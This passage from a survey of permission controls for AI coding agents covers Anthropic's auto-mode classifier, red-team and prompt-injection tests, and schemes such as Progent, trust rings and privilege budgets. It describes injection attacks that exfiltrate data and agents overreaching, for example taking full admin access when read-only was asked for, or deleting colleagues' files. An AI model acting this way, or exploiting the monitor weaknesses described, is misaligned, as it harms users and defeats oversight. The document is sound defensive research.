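The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower one runs only occasionally. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

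| Actions | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from employees' everyday use | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it lowers the false-block rate and raises the miss rate. In 10,000 harmless actions, it would reduce false blocks from 850 to 40. The effect on misses is less certain because the 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in only 52 overeager actions. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

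In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the history on the server. The classifier found apparent approval but did not check whether it covered that action. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

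The instructions already treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and they treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked it because the role went far beyond the request.

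#### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose, which could lead it to approve a bad action. Anthropic also leaves out tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. A separate scanner checks tool results for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier became less accurate on the overeager actions. Withholding the user's messages along with these produced the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. OpenAI instead gives its reviewer some tool output, which can supply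 such facts but can also carry an attacker's text.

An agent can also delegate part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives the main agent's instructions as though they came from the user, so anything it does may seem authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over. When the subagent returns its work, auto mode checks its actions again in case it read something malicious while working.

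An agent whose request is blocked receives the reason and can try a safer approach, as in Codex. After 3 consecutive refusals or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who approved every action carefully. The tester study suggests that the second group is small. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

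### Tests with outside groups

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the strengthened classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old one had caught.

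Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks that Anthropic had worked from, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The testers ran each scenario ten times per model.

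| Model | Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | None beyond the model | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence about the classifier because Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so there was little left for it to stop. The 720 attempts on each model also came from only 72 scenarios, so the result is less precise than it would be with 720 separate scenarios.

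The comparison with Codex has other complications. The testers used the versions that were public on 17 July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection, which left out safeguards that both companies build into theirs. It had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which gave none of the tested models an obvious advantage.

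Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying at a conference that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hostile code could still run under auto mode. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports success rates as high as 80%, but each rate comes from only five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

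#### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The highest published miss rate comes from requests with no attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code to do 128 routine software operations tasks, which involved deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The researchers varied how precisely the user described the target, how many things the description could match and how important the affected system was. Everything ran in containers with simulated tools.

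The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each one with a list of permitted targets, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. Of the 142 actions that went beyond the permitted targets, auto mode allowed 115, a miss rate of 81.0%.

This figure combines two problems, one of which is that auto mode does not review edits to files inside the project folder. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. The simulated systems kept their records in these files, so when the agent could not find the usual command, it could delete a stored object by editing the file that listed it. On a real cluster, editing a local file would not usually cancel a job. But some real projects keep files that control live systems, and there the exemption would matter.

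The classifier reviewed the other 160 actions, but it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It blocked more of both kinds on the more important systems. It seemed to react more to the breadth of a command than to who owned the target, since it rarely flagged deleting one colleague's branch but did flag deleting several at once. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

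Ji and colleagues stress that their figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected overeager actions from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues designed tasks that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested only the April 2026 version with one model, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

### Rules that the user never stated

A reviewer can approve a forbidden action because it judges badly or because it was never given the rule. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes. They ran Ji and colleagues' 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, a similar agent that uses Alibaba's Qwen models.

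The agents proposed 143 actions on targets outside the permitted set. The reviewers approved 54% of them in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but did not say whose files. The benchmark's answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the action. When Yang and colleagues added the restriction to the request, the reviewer blocked the same action.

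They found that 132 of the 143 actions broke only rules of this kind, which appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. They then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch but not listing the permitted targets. Each product's reviewer judged the recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules stated |
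|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. Claude Code's reviewer also varied when judging the same 24 forbidden actions under the original requests, missing 13 the first time and 10 and 16 in later rounds. Differences of a few percentage points between products therefore mean little, but the effect of stating the rules is much larger than this variation. Stating them reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a reviewer stricter or more lenient usually reduces one and increases the other.

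Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not make up for the missing rules. Missed forbidden actions rose from 77 to 82 of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, but the model declined to answer any of the 197 second-stage questions, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. False blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

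More information alone did not help either. In a common test with nine models, the miss rate stayed at about 60% when tool output was added, and then details of each target, such as its owner. Being told that a file belongs to a colleague does not help a reviewer that has no rule about colleagues' files. Stating the rules reduced the miss rate in the same test from 58% to 9%, and adding tool output then lowered it to 2%.

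An experiment by Yang and colleagues is relevant to Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from its classifier. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier tool result. When the models were given the rules but not the results, they still missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when they also saw the results. The results contained no injected text, so the experiment measured the benefit of showing them but not the risk.

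Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. Some errors remained even when it correctly rated the authorisation as poor. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 forbidden actions that rating. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible. Users who explicitly forbid an action probably expect it to be blocked even if the harm would be minor.

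Yang and colleagues also reran the complete tasks with the rules stated. No agent proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% in Claude Code, from 34% to 99% in Codex and from 21% to 49% in Qwen Code, which often got stuck on an unrelated problem. Clear instructions thus prevented the dangerous requests, which is better than relying on a reviewer to catch them.

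These findings change what the 81% means. Ji and colleagues presented their labels as a mechanical application of limits in the prompts, but most of the forbidden actions in the later study broke limits that the prompts did not contain. A human reviewer with the same information might have approved many of them. But the reviewers were still partly at fault. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a prompt that doesn't mention a colleague's files gives no permission to delete them, and Anthropic's instructions follow the same principle. A reviewer that applied it consistently would have refused the deletion or asked whose files the user meant.

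The remedy is also harder to use in practice than in a test. Yang and colleagues wrote their rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. A user who types a short request does not know which distinctions will matter, and nobody has tested how partial or mistaken rules would perform. Some rules hold for every task, so an organisation can write them once. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, an organisation can specify which repositories, storage areas and domains the classifier should treat as trusted. The user has to supply the rules that depend on the task, perhaps by answering the agent's questions. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often an agent would need to ask, and too many questions could bring back the fatigue that automatic review was meant to relieve.

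### Effects that the command does not show

A reviewer can also know all the rules and still not know what a command will do. A command that runs a project's clean-up script may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the script. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Caper, a system that runs the command before the reviewer decides.

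Caper saves a copy of the agent's container and runs the command in the container with the network disabled. It records which files the command changes, whether it reads any credentials and where it tries to connect. A language model receives a short report of these effects along with the user's request, the history and the command. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and shows the agent the output. If the model refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason. An approved command runs only once, so Caper doesn't repeat steps that have already succeeded.

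The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool with a harmless name deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer that sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart.

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
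| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects observed in the trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a tool's effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them in a trial run, but it left the reviewer suspicious of harmless tools, and the trial run removed most of that suspicion. In one task, a user asked the agent to update a database, and the update script also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer refused. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user wanted.

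Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, keeping the agent and reviewing model the same. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both models came from companies other than Anthropic, so these are not the rates a normal Claude Code user would see. The researchers did not test Codex's Auto-review, because most of the harm in these tasks occurs inside the workspace and would never reach it.

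The trial run adds about half a second to each approved command, and a decision takes about three seconds in total. The larger limitation is that Caper can undo only changes inside the container. It has to block or imitate outside servers during the trial, so it cannot show what a command would do to a real remote database. It also observes only one run, so it could miss a program that causes harm only after the trial, or an agent that spreads a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who knew about it and tried such methods.

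## Raising and lowering access over time

A one-time approval leaves an agent's standing access unchanged, so an agent that needs the same privilege every day has to request it every day. Other schemes change the standing access, which can depend on the agent's record, its current task, or a budget that runs down while the agent holds extra privileges. These schemes need rules for removing access as well as granting it. Otherwise, privileges accumulate and the agent eventually has the broad, permanent access that least privilege is meant to prevent.

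| Access depends on | What raises it | What lowers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trust score | Completed tasks and compliance with policy | Violations, and time without good signals | Software, using thresholds the organisation sets |
| A skill's record | Repeated reliable use under supervision | One safety violation | The software that runs the skill |
| The assigned task | A task that needs more | The end of the task | A classifier, within fixed limits |
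| The task as it develops | An approved change to the policy | New information that narrows the task | A model proposes, and an approver rules on anything wider |
| A budget | A request the budget can support | An expired lease, early release or an empty budget | The software that issues credentials, within limits people set |

### Access that depends on a record

In April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks agents' actions against a policy before they run. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, each agent has a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that changes with its behaviour. In the Microsoft blog post *Agent Governance Toolkit*, mosiddi (2026) explains that this score places the agent in one of four "rings", a name borrowed from the privilege levels in computer processors.

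| Ring | Score | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (untrusted) | Below 400 | Read, and run code only in a sandbox |
| 2 (user) | 400 to 699 | Use standard tools within its assigned scope |
| 1 (supervisor) | 700 to 899 | Use more powerful tools and coordinate other agents |
| 0 (kernel) | 900 or more | Use the whole system and change policies |

New agents start in Ring 3 and can move up depending on a score based on completed tasks, compliance with policy and violations. The score decays without positive signals, so even a trusted agent gradually loses access if it is idle. If more than 1% of an agent's actions break policy, the toolkit restricts the agent until its record recovers. Organisations can change the number of rings, the thresholds and each ring's time and memory limits.

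The 1% rule alone would let an agent attempt 100 forbidden actions in every 10,000. The policy engine should block the ones it recognises, and an organisation can configure the engine to lower an agent's trust level when it classifies an action as destructive. A more basic problem is that agents in Ring 0 can change policies, so an agent with a high enough score would join the trusted computing base and could rewrite the rules that restrain it.

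Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control*, the toolkit's specification, is stricter about this. Its score runs from 0 to 1. Ring 2 covers reversible actions and requires a score above 0.60. Ring 1 covers irreversible actions and requires a score above 0.95 plus consensus. A human engineer must attest to every Ring 0 operation. The specification also allows temporary promotion to a higher ring. Other Microsoft documentation gives new agents with a valid identity a score of 500, which would put them in Ring 2 under the April thresholds, not Ring 3. An organisation therefore can't rely on the announcement to know how much access a new agent will have.

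Microsoft's published figures mostly describe the software's reliability and speed. The launch post reports more than 9,500 software tests, and Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor* lists 644 passing tests and a 268-microsecond delay for the component that manages the rings. Such tests can show that the software moves agents between rings as designed, but not that the rings reduce harm. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports a safety test with 60 prompts, in which agents that had only written safety instructions broke policy 26.67% of the time. This result supports enforcing rules outside the model, but it doesn't show whether a trust score identifies the agents that deserve more access.

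Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, object that the toolkit's policy engine runs in the same process as the agents it governs. They add that checking a tool's parameters cannot control the actions of a program that the tool starts. They are promoting a rival design, but they quote Microsoft's own description of the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container with the toolkit, which helps protect the host but still leaves the policy engine inside the container with the agent.

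#### Tiers for skills

A record can also belong to a skill, a reusable package of instructions or code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such skills, propose four tiers of trust:

1. The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
2. The agent can read the skill's instructions.
3. The skill can act, but the user approves each action or a sandbox confines it.
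4. The skill acts without individual approvals, within preset limits and under monitoring.

Untrusted skills start in Tier 1, and moving up requires evidence of where the skill came from. A skill that behaves reliably over several uses in Tier 3 can move to Tier 4, but a single safety violation should demote it. Demotion should be easier than promotion because wrongly promoting a skill lets harmful code run unsupervised, whereas the user only has to give some extra approvals if a skill is wrongly demoted. Jiang and colleagues don't specify how many uses are enough for promotion. Demotion also depends on somebody detecting the violation.

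The software that runs the skill has to control moves between tiers, because a malicious skill's description could otherwise get it promoted. Tier 2 has a similar weakness, because instructions in the model's context can lead the agent to misuse tools it already has. The tier therefore offers real protection only if the agent needs separate approval to use any tool while it reads the instructions.

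Jiang and colleagues are concerned because of attacks on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, where researchers found 1,184 malicious skills. The most downloaded skill had nine vulnerabilities, and 4,000 fake downloads had inflated its ranking. Popularity is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what a skill did when it ran. The four tiers are a proposal, and the survey reports no test of whether they would have prevented such attacks.

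*After the Party* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw skill registry, warns against combining separate checks into one trust score, because a skill can have a complete description without having been reviewed, and scanners can agree and still be wrong. Microsoft's score has a similar problem. It combines completed tasks with compliance, so there is no way to tell from a score of 700 how much the agent earned by working safely and how much by finishing its work. Both record-based schemes also assume that a clean record justifies promotion, but whether it does depends on what the record contains.

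### Access that depends on the task

Even an agent with an excellent record needs few privileges to summarise one document. Another approach is to work out the necessary permissions when somebody assigns the task, and give the agent only those. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a design that combines three controls:

- A **role ceiling** lists the permissions that the user's department may ever need.
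- A **classifier** reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- **Prohibition rules** remove one of a pair of permissions that are dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read a database loses the ability to make web requests, unless company policy gives its department a reason to do both.

The agent receives a permission only if all three controls allow it. Credentials for any other permission never enter its environment, so it can't misuse them. Its permissions stay fixed during a task, and each new task gets a new set.

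Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks from a fictional company with six departments and kept 100 for testing. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small enough for a company to run itself. The 15 possible permissions were each worth one to three points, depending on their risk, and totaled 31 points.

The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of these points, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. The average task kept permissions worth about 4.9 points, of which about 0.5 were unnecessary. This is a large improvement over assigning permissions by role, which companies usually do because people would take too long to work out permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out its permissions in well under a second.

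The 84.4% figure is misleading by itself because it counts every permission removed, including those the agent needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier alone left 21% of the tasks without at least one necessary permission, and adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%. These tasks would either fail or require a boundary request.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. The classifier had to omit a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its average precision had to be at least 0.90. (Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needs.) No version met both conditions. At standard settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 omitted a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large.

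When the prohibition rules ran after the classifier, they never removed anything. Noyan then tested them without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. They reduced the risk points of three departments' role ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would not have used both permissions in a forbidden pair. Noyan concludes that the rules should apply when an agent tries to use the second permission in a pair, rather than when it holds both, but has not tested this.

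All 600 tasks were harmless, so the results do not show how the design performs under attack. The agent can't influence the classifier once work has begun, but an attacker who can alter the task description could make the classifier grant too much access.

### Narrowing automatically and widening with approval

A task description often leaves out information that the agent discovers only later. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates an agent's permissions while the agent works. A language model uses the user's request to write an initial policy specifying which tools the agent can call and with which arguments. Progent blocks every call that the policy doesn't allow. As results come in, the model proposes changes to the policy.

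In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model proposes letting the agent read emails, look up the user's Slack details and post messages. This widens the policy, so it needs approval. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model restricts messages to that name, and Progent applies this narrower rule automatically.

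One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this instruction leads the model to propose letting the agent send email, Progent classifies the proposal as widening the agent's access, and the approver can refuse it.

The distinction between narrower and wider does not depend on the model's judgement. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *A*(*P*′) the set that a proposed policy *P*′ would allow. The change is a narrowing if

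*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. Rice's theorem does not rule out this check because the solver compares simple rules about names and arguments, not programs. If the new policy would allow such a call, the change needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

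Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on two sets of tasks that included injected instructions. In AgentDojo, which simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work, the share fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. In ASB, which covers ten types of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

In both tests, however, Progent automatically approved every change that widened access, to imitate a careless user. The improvement therefore came from the narrow policies the model wrote, not from the approval step. The initial policy, without any updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

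The safest automatic setting was to refuse every update that would widen the agent's access, although the agent then can't gain access that its task turns out to need. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every update that would widen access. Only 6% of updates required approval, which should limit reviewer fatigue. But the reviewer in this test carefully removed inappropriate rules, and Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests that many users would not.

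*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that injected text in tool results could cause Progent's updates to loosen its restrictions. The solver prevents this unless it is approved, but an approver who accepts everything would still allow it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that approval mistakes and vague requests can leave a policy too broad. They also exclude attacks that use only the access the task needs.

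That exclusion is broad for coding agents, because a task that requires running commands may need a shell tool, and a rule about the text of a command has the weaknesses of rule matching described earlier. Shi and colleagues tried Progent with OpenHands, a coding agent, but on AgentDojo's simulated tasks instead of programming. They connected Progent through a proxy, which needs no changes to the agent but cannot control its built-in tools.

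### Access that depends on a budget

By default, Progent requires approval for any widening, whether the agent wants to read one more file or delete a database. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose charging for extra access according to how dangerous it is. Small extensions are cheap and need no human decision, while more dangerous ones use up an allowance quickly. The proposal has five main parts:

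- The **baseline** is the small set of privileges that the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The **envelope** is the most that the agent can hold without its owner changing the policy.
- The **ceiling** is a set of operations and combinations that the agent must never hold. The organisation's security staff set it.
- A **lease** is a temporary grant of one privilege above the baseline. More powerful privileges have shorter leases, such as up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
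- The **budget** is an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum. Holding anything above the baseline uses it up.

A component called the issuer, which is outside the agent's control, grants credentials and enforces all of these limits. If a request is within the envelope and the ceiling, the issuer grants it as long as the budget could support the agent's total access for a set time, ten minutes in the paper's example. If the budget is too low, the issuer asks the owner. The agent's access returns to the baseline when its leases expire, when it gives them up, or when the budget reaches zero.

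The baseline can also change, but more slowly. An audit lists privileges that the agent has leased in a large share of its recent tasks as candidates to add, and baseline privileges that it has stopped using as candidates to remove. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a privilege but not that holding it permanently is safe.

#### How the price rises

Each privilege has a power *w*, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The cost per minute is the total power of the leased privileges, with two adjustments:

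cost per minute = *s* × (sum of *h* × *w* over all leased privileges)

The factor *h* penalizes repeated requests. It starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, including refused ones. In the paper's example, each request adds 0.25 to the *h* of the next one, and this increase halves every 30 minutes.

The factor *s*, called stiffness, depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. The main combination in the paper has three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. An agent with all three could read an attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it to the attacker. If φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has, then

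*s* = 1 / (1 − φ).

With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and *s* is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and *s* is 3. With all three, φ would be 1 and the price infinite, but the issuer refuses such a request before calculating a price, whatever the budget and even if an owner has approved extra.

Stiffness multiplies the cost of every lease the agent holds, so acquiring a second property also raises the cost of existing leases. Splitting a large request into small ones raises the total because of *h*. Without *h*, the total would depend only on the agent's current leases and the session's properties, so splitting the request would make no difference.

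#### Fixing a build

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a coding agent whose user maintains a public repository, A, contributes to another public repository, D, and owns 48 private ones. The baseline lets the agent read the issues (bug reports and requests) on A and D. Anyone can write an issue, so every session starts with the untrusted-input property. The envelope covers reading and writing the code in all 50 repositories and opening pull requests (proposed code changes). Private code counts as sensitive data, and writing to a public repository counts as an outside channel. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units per minute.

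The user asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. Read access to A's code would use 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access would add the outside-channel property, so the two privileges together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute.

The agent first leases only read access and finds the fault in six minutes, at a cost of 9 units. It then requests write access. Because of the recent request, *h* is about 1.22 for this lease, so the total rate is (1 + 1.22 × 3) × 3, or about 14 units per minute. The agent finishes six minutes later and gives up both privileges after spending a total of 93 units. Leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units and kept write access open more than three times as long.

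The scheme shows the agent these prices, along with the cost of privileges it holds but isn't using. The agent has a reason to save its budget because it would have to stop work if the budget ran out. But the careful behaviour in the example is an assumption. Parkinson and colleagues cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose unnecessarily privileged tools over 30% of the time. The researchers don't know whether showing prices would change this, or whether agents might do the task less well to save budget.

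The issuer's limits apply even if the agent ignores the prices. Over any period, the agent's power above its baseline, multiplied by the minutes it holds that power, can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and any extra the owner approves. An agent that starts with 600 units could hold at most 15 read privileges for an hour, and fewer once stiffness raises the price.

Elastic least privilege is only a proposal, and nobody has tested it in the field. The paper's example comes from a short simulation with numbers chosen to make the scheme's behaviour visible.

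### When permitted steps add up to harm

Granting access in small steps can let an agent do something nobody authorised, even when each step is permissible. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of names. Reading a file and updating a DNS record are both routine. But the value is the server's credential, which works like a password, and whoever controls the domain can read it once it is in the record.

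*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a similar failure reported by the security company Snyk. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page instructs the agent to read a local file with one tool and send the contents away with another. Each call looks valid on its own. A trust score could make this worse, because every permitted step that succeeds would raise the agent's score.

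Checking each tool call more carefully is not enough to catch unsafe sequences of calls. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested a system that checks both individual calls and combinations of them. Without the combination check, the system still judged single calls correctly but failed on sequences it should have blocked.

#### How the ceiling responds

Parkinson and colleagues make properties last for the whole session. If an agent reads private code and then loses access to it, the code is still in the model's context, so the session keeps the sensitive-data property until somebody discards that context. The agent can't remove the property by starting a new session, because only a task from the owner creates one, or by using subagents, because they inherit the session's properties.

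The second half of the worked example shows the effect. At minute 90, the agent starts summarising the issues in D. An attacker has planted instructions in one of them for the agent to gather the user's private code and make it public.

- **Starting at minute 92**, the agent asks to read another private repository every minute. The session now has two properties, so *s* is 3. Repeated requests raise *h* from 1.16 to 2.97 by the eighth repository, and the cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute.
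- **At minute 96**, it tries to open a pull request on D, which would publish the code. This would add the third property, so the issuer refuses.
- **At minute 100**, the budget cannot support a ninth repository. The issuer asks the owner, and adds the agent's next 21 requests to the same question. The owner sees one strange request for 22 private repositories during a task to summarise issues.
- **Just after minute 110**, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.
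- **At minute 125**, it tries another pull request. It no longer has access to any private code, but the session still has the sensitive-data property, so the issuer refuses again.

The ceiling prevented the leak, while the budget only limited the agent to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. If the issuer had checked only current access, the agent could have published any private code still in its context at minute 125.

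#### Where this answer stops

The ceiling blocks only the combinations that someone has listed. In the build-fixing task, the session combined untrusted input with write access to a public repository, which the rules allow under stricter requirements. An injected instruction in an issue could have led the agent to add harmful code to A. The ceiling also doesn't stop an overeager agent from deleting the wrong files in a folder where it has permission to write.

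The properties must also be correct. The ceiling would stop the DNS leak only if the session contained untrusted input and somebody had labelled the credential file as sensitive and the DNS update as an outside channel. Every way for the agent to act must also pass through the issuer, which Parkinson and colleagues consider the most demanding assumption. If a tool stores its own credential, the agent can use privileges that the issuer doesn't count.

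An agent can also do harm within its limits. It can leak data within seconds of gaining access, long before a lease expires, and cancelling a credential takes time. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that irreversible operations either be forbidden by the ceiling or require approval each time.

The properties also depend on a session's context, memory and caches disappearing when it ends, and they don't cover data after the agent passes it to an unrelated program or person. An attacker could therefore plant something in one session and use it in another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little evidence of how well any defence works against them.

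The same rule blocks legitimate work. A user may want an agent to move private code into a public repository, but the ceiling forbids this once the session also contains untrusted input. Starting another session doesn't help if the agent has to reread the same material. Either the owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted process has to produce a clean copy for a separate session.

Tracking the data itself could allow more of this work. Zhang and colleagues built AGATE, which records passages that an agent reads and looks for them in anything the agent later sends across a protected boundary. AGATE also ties each approval to an exact tool call, with an expiry time and a limited number of uses. Approved calls still go through the data check.

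In principle, such a system can let an agent publish something after reading private files, as long as the published text doesn't come from them. But in the tests, rewriting the data in a tool call's parameters got past the check. The session-wide properties would have prevented this if their labels were right. AGATE also refused actions in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because ordinary work often copies text from one place to another.

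## What counts as evidence that code can have more access

Schemes for raising access rely on different kinds of evidence. A task classifier predicts which privileges the work needs, a trust score summarizes past behaviour, and a compiler like TACIT's can rule out certain actions in advance. Whether code needs a privilege, whether it has behaved well so far, and whether it can be shown never to misuse the privilege are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. For example, a backup program needs to read every file on a disk, but this does not show that it will keep the files private.

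### Testing whether a task needs a privilege

How often an agent uses a privilege is weak evidence of need, because the agent might have managed without it. A more direct test is to take the privilege away and see whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the instruction files that many software projects keep for coding agents, which describe the project's conventions and build steps. An attacker who can edit one of these files may add an instruction unrelated to the user's task, such as uploading an archive to another computer.

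In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to rename a function, and the project's instruction file contains such an upload. Aletheia tests the file in four steps:

1. A language model lists the permissions that the file's instructions call for. The upload needs three: reading the archive, running a transfer program and connecting to the other computer.
2. Aletheia prepares one sandbox that grants all the listed permissions, and one restricted sandbox for each permission, with only that permission missing.
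3. An agent does the task once in each sandbox, always starting from the same copy of the project. It still reads the instruction to upload the archive, even where the sandbox prevents it.
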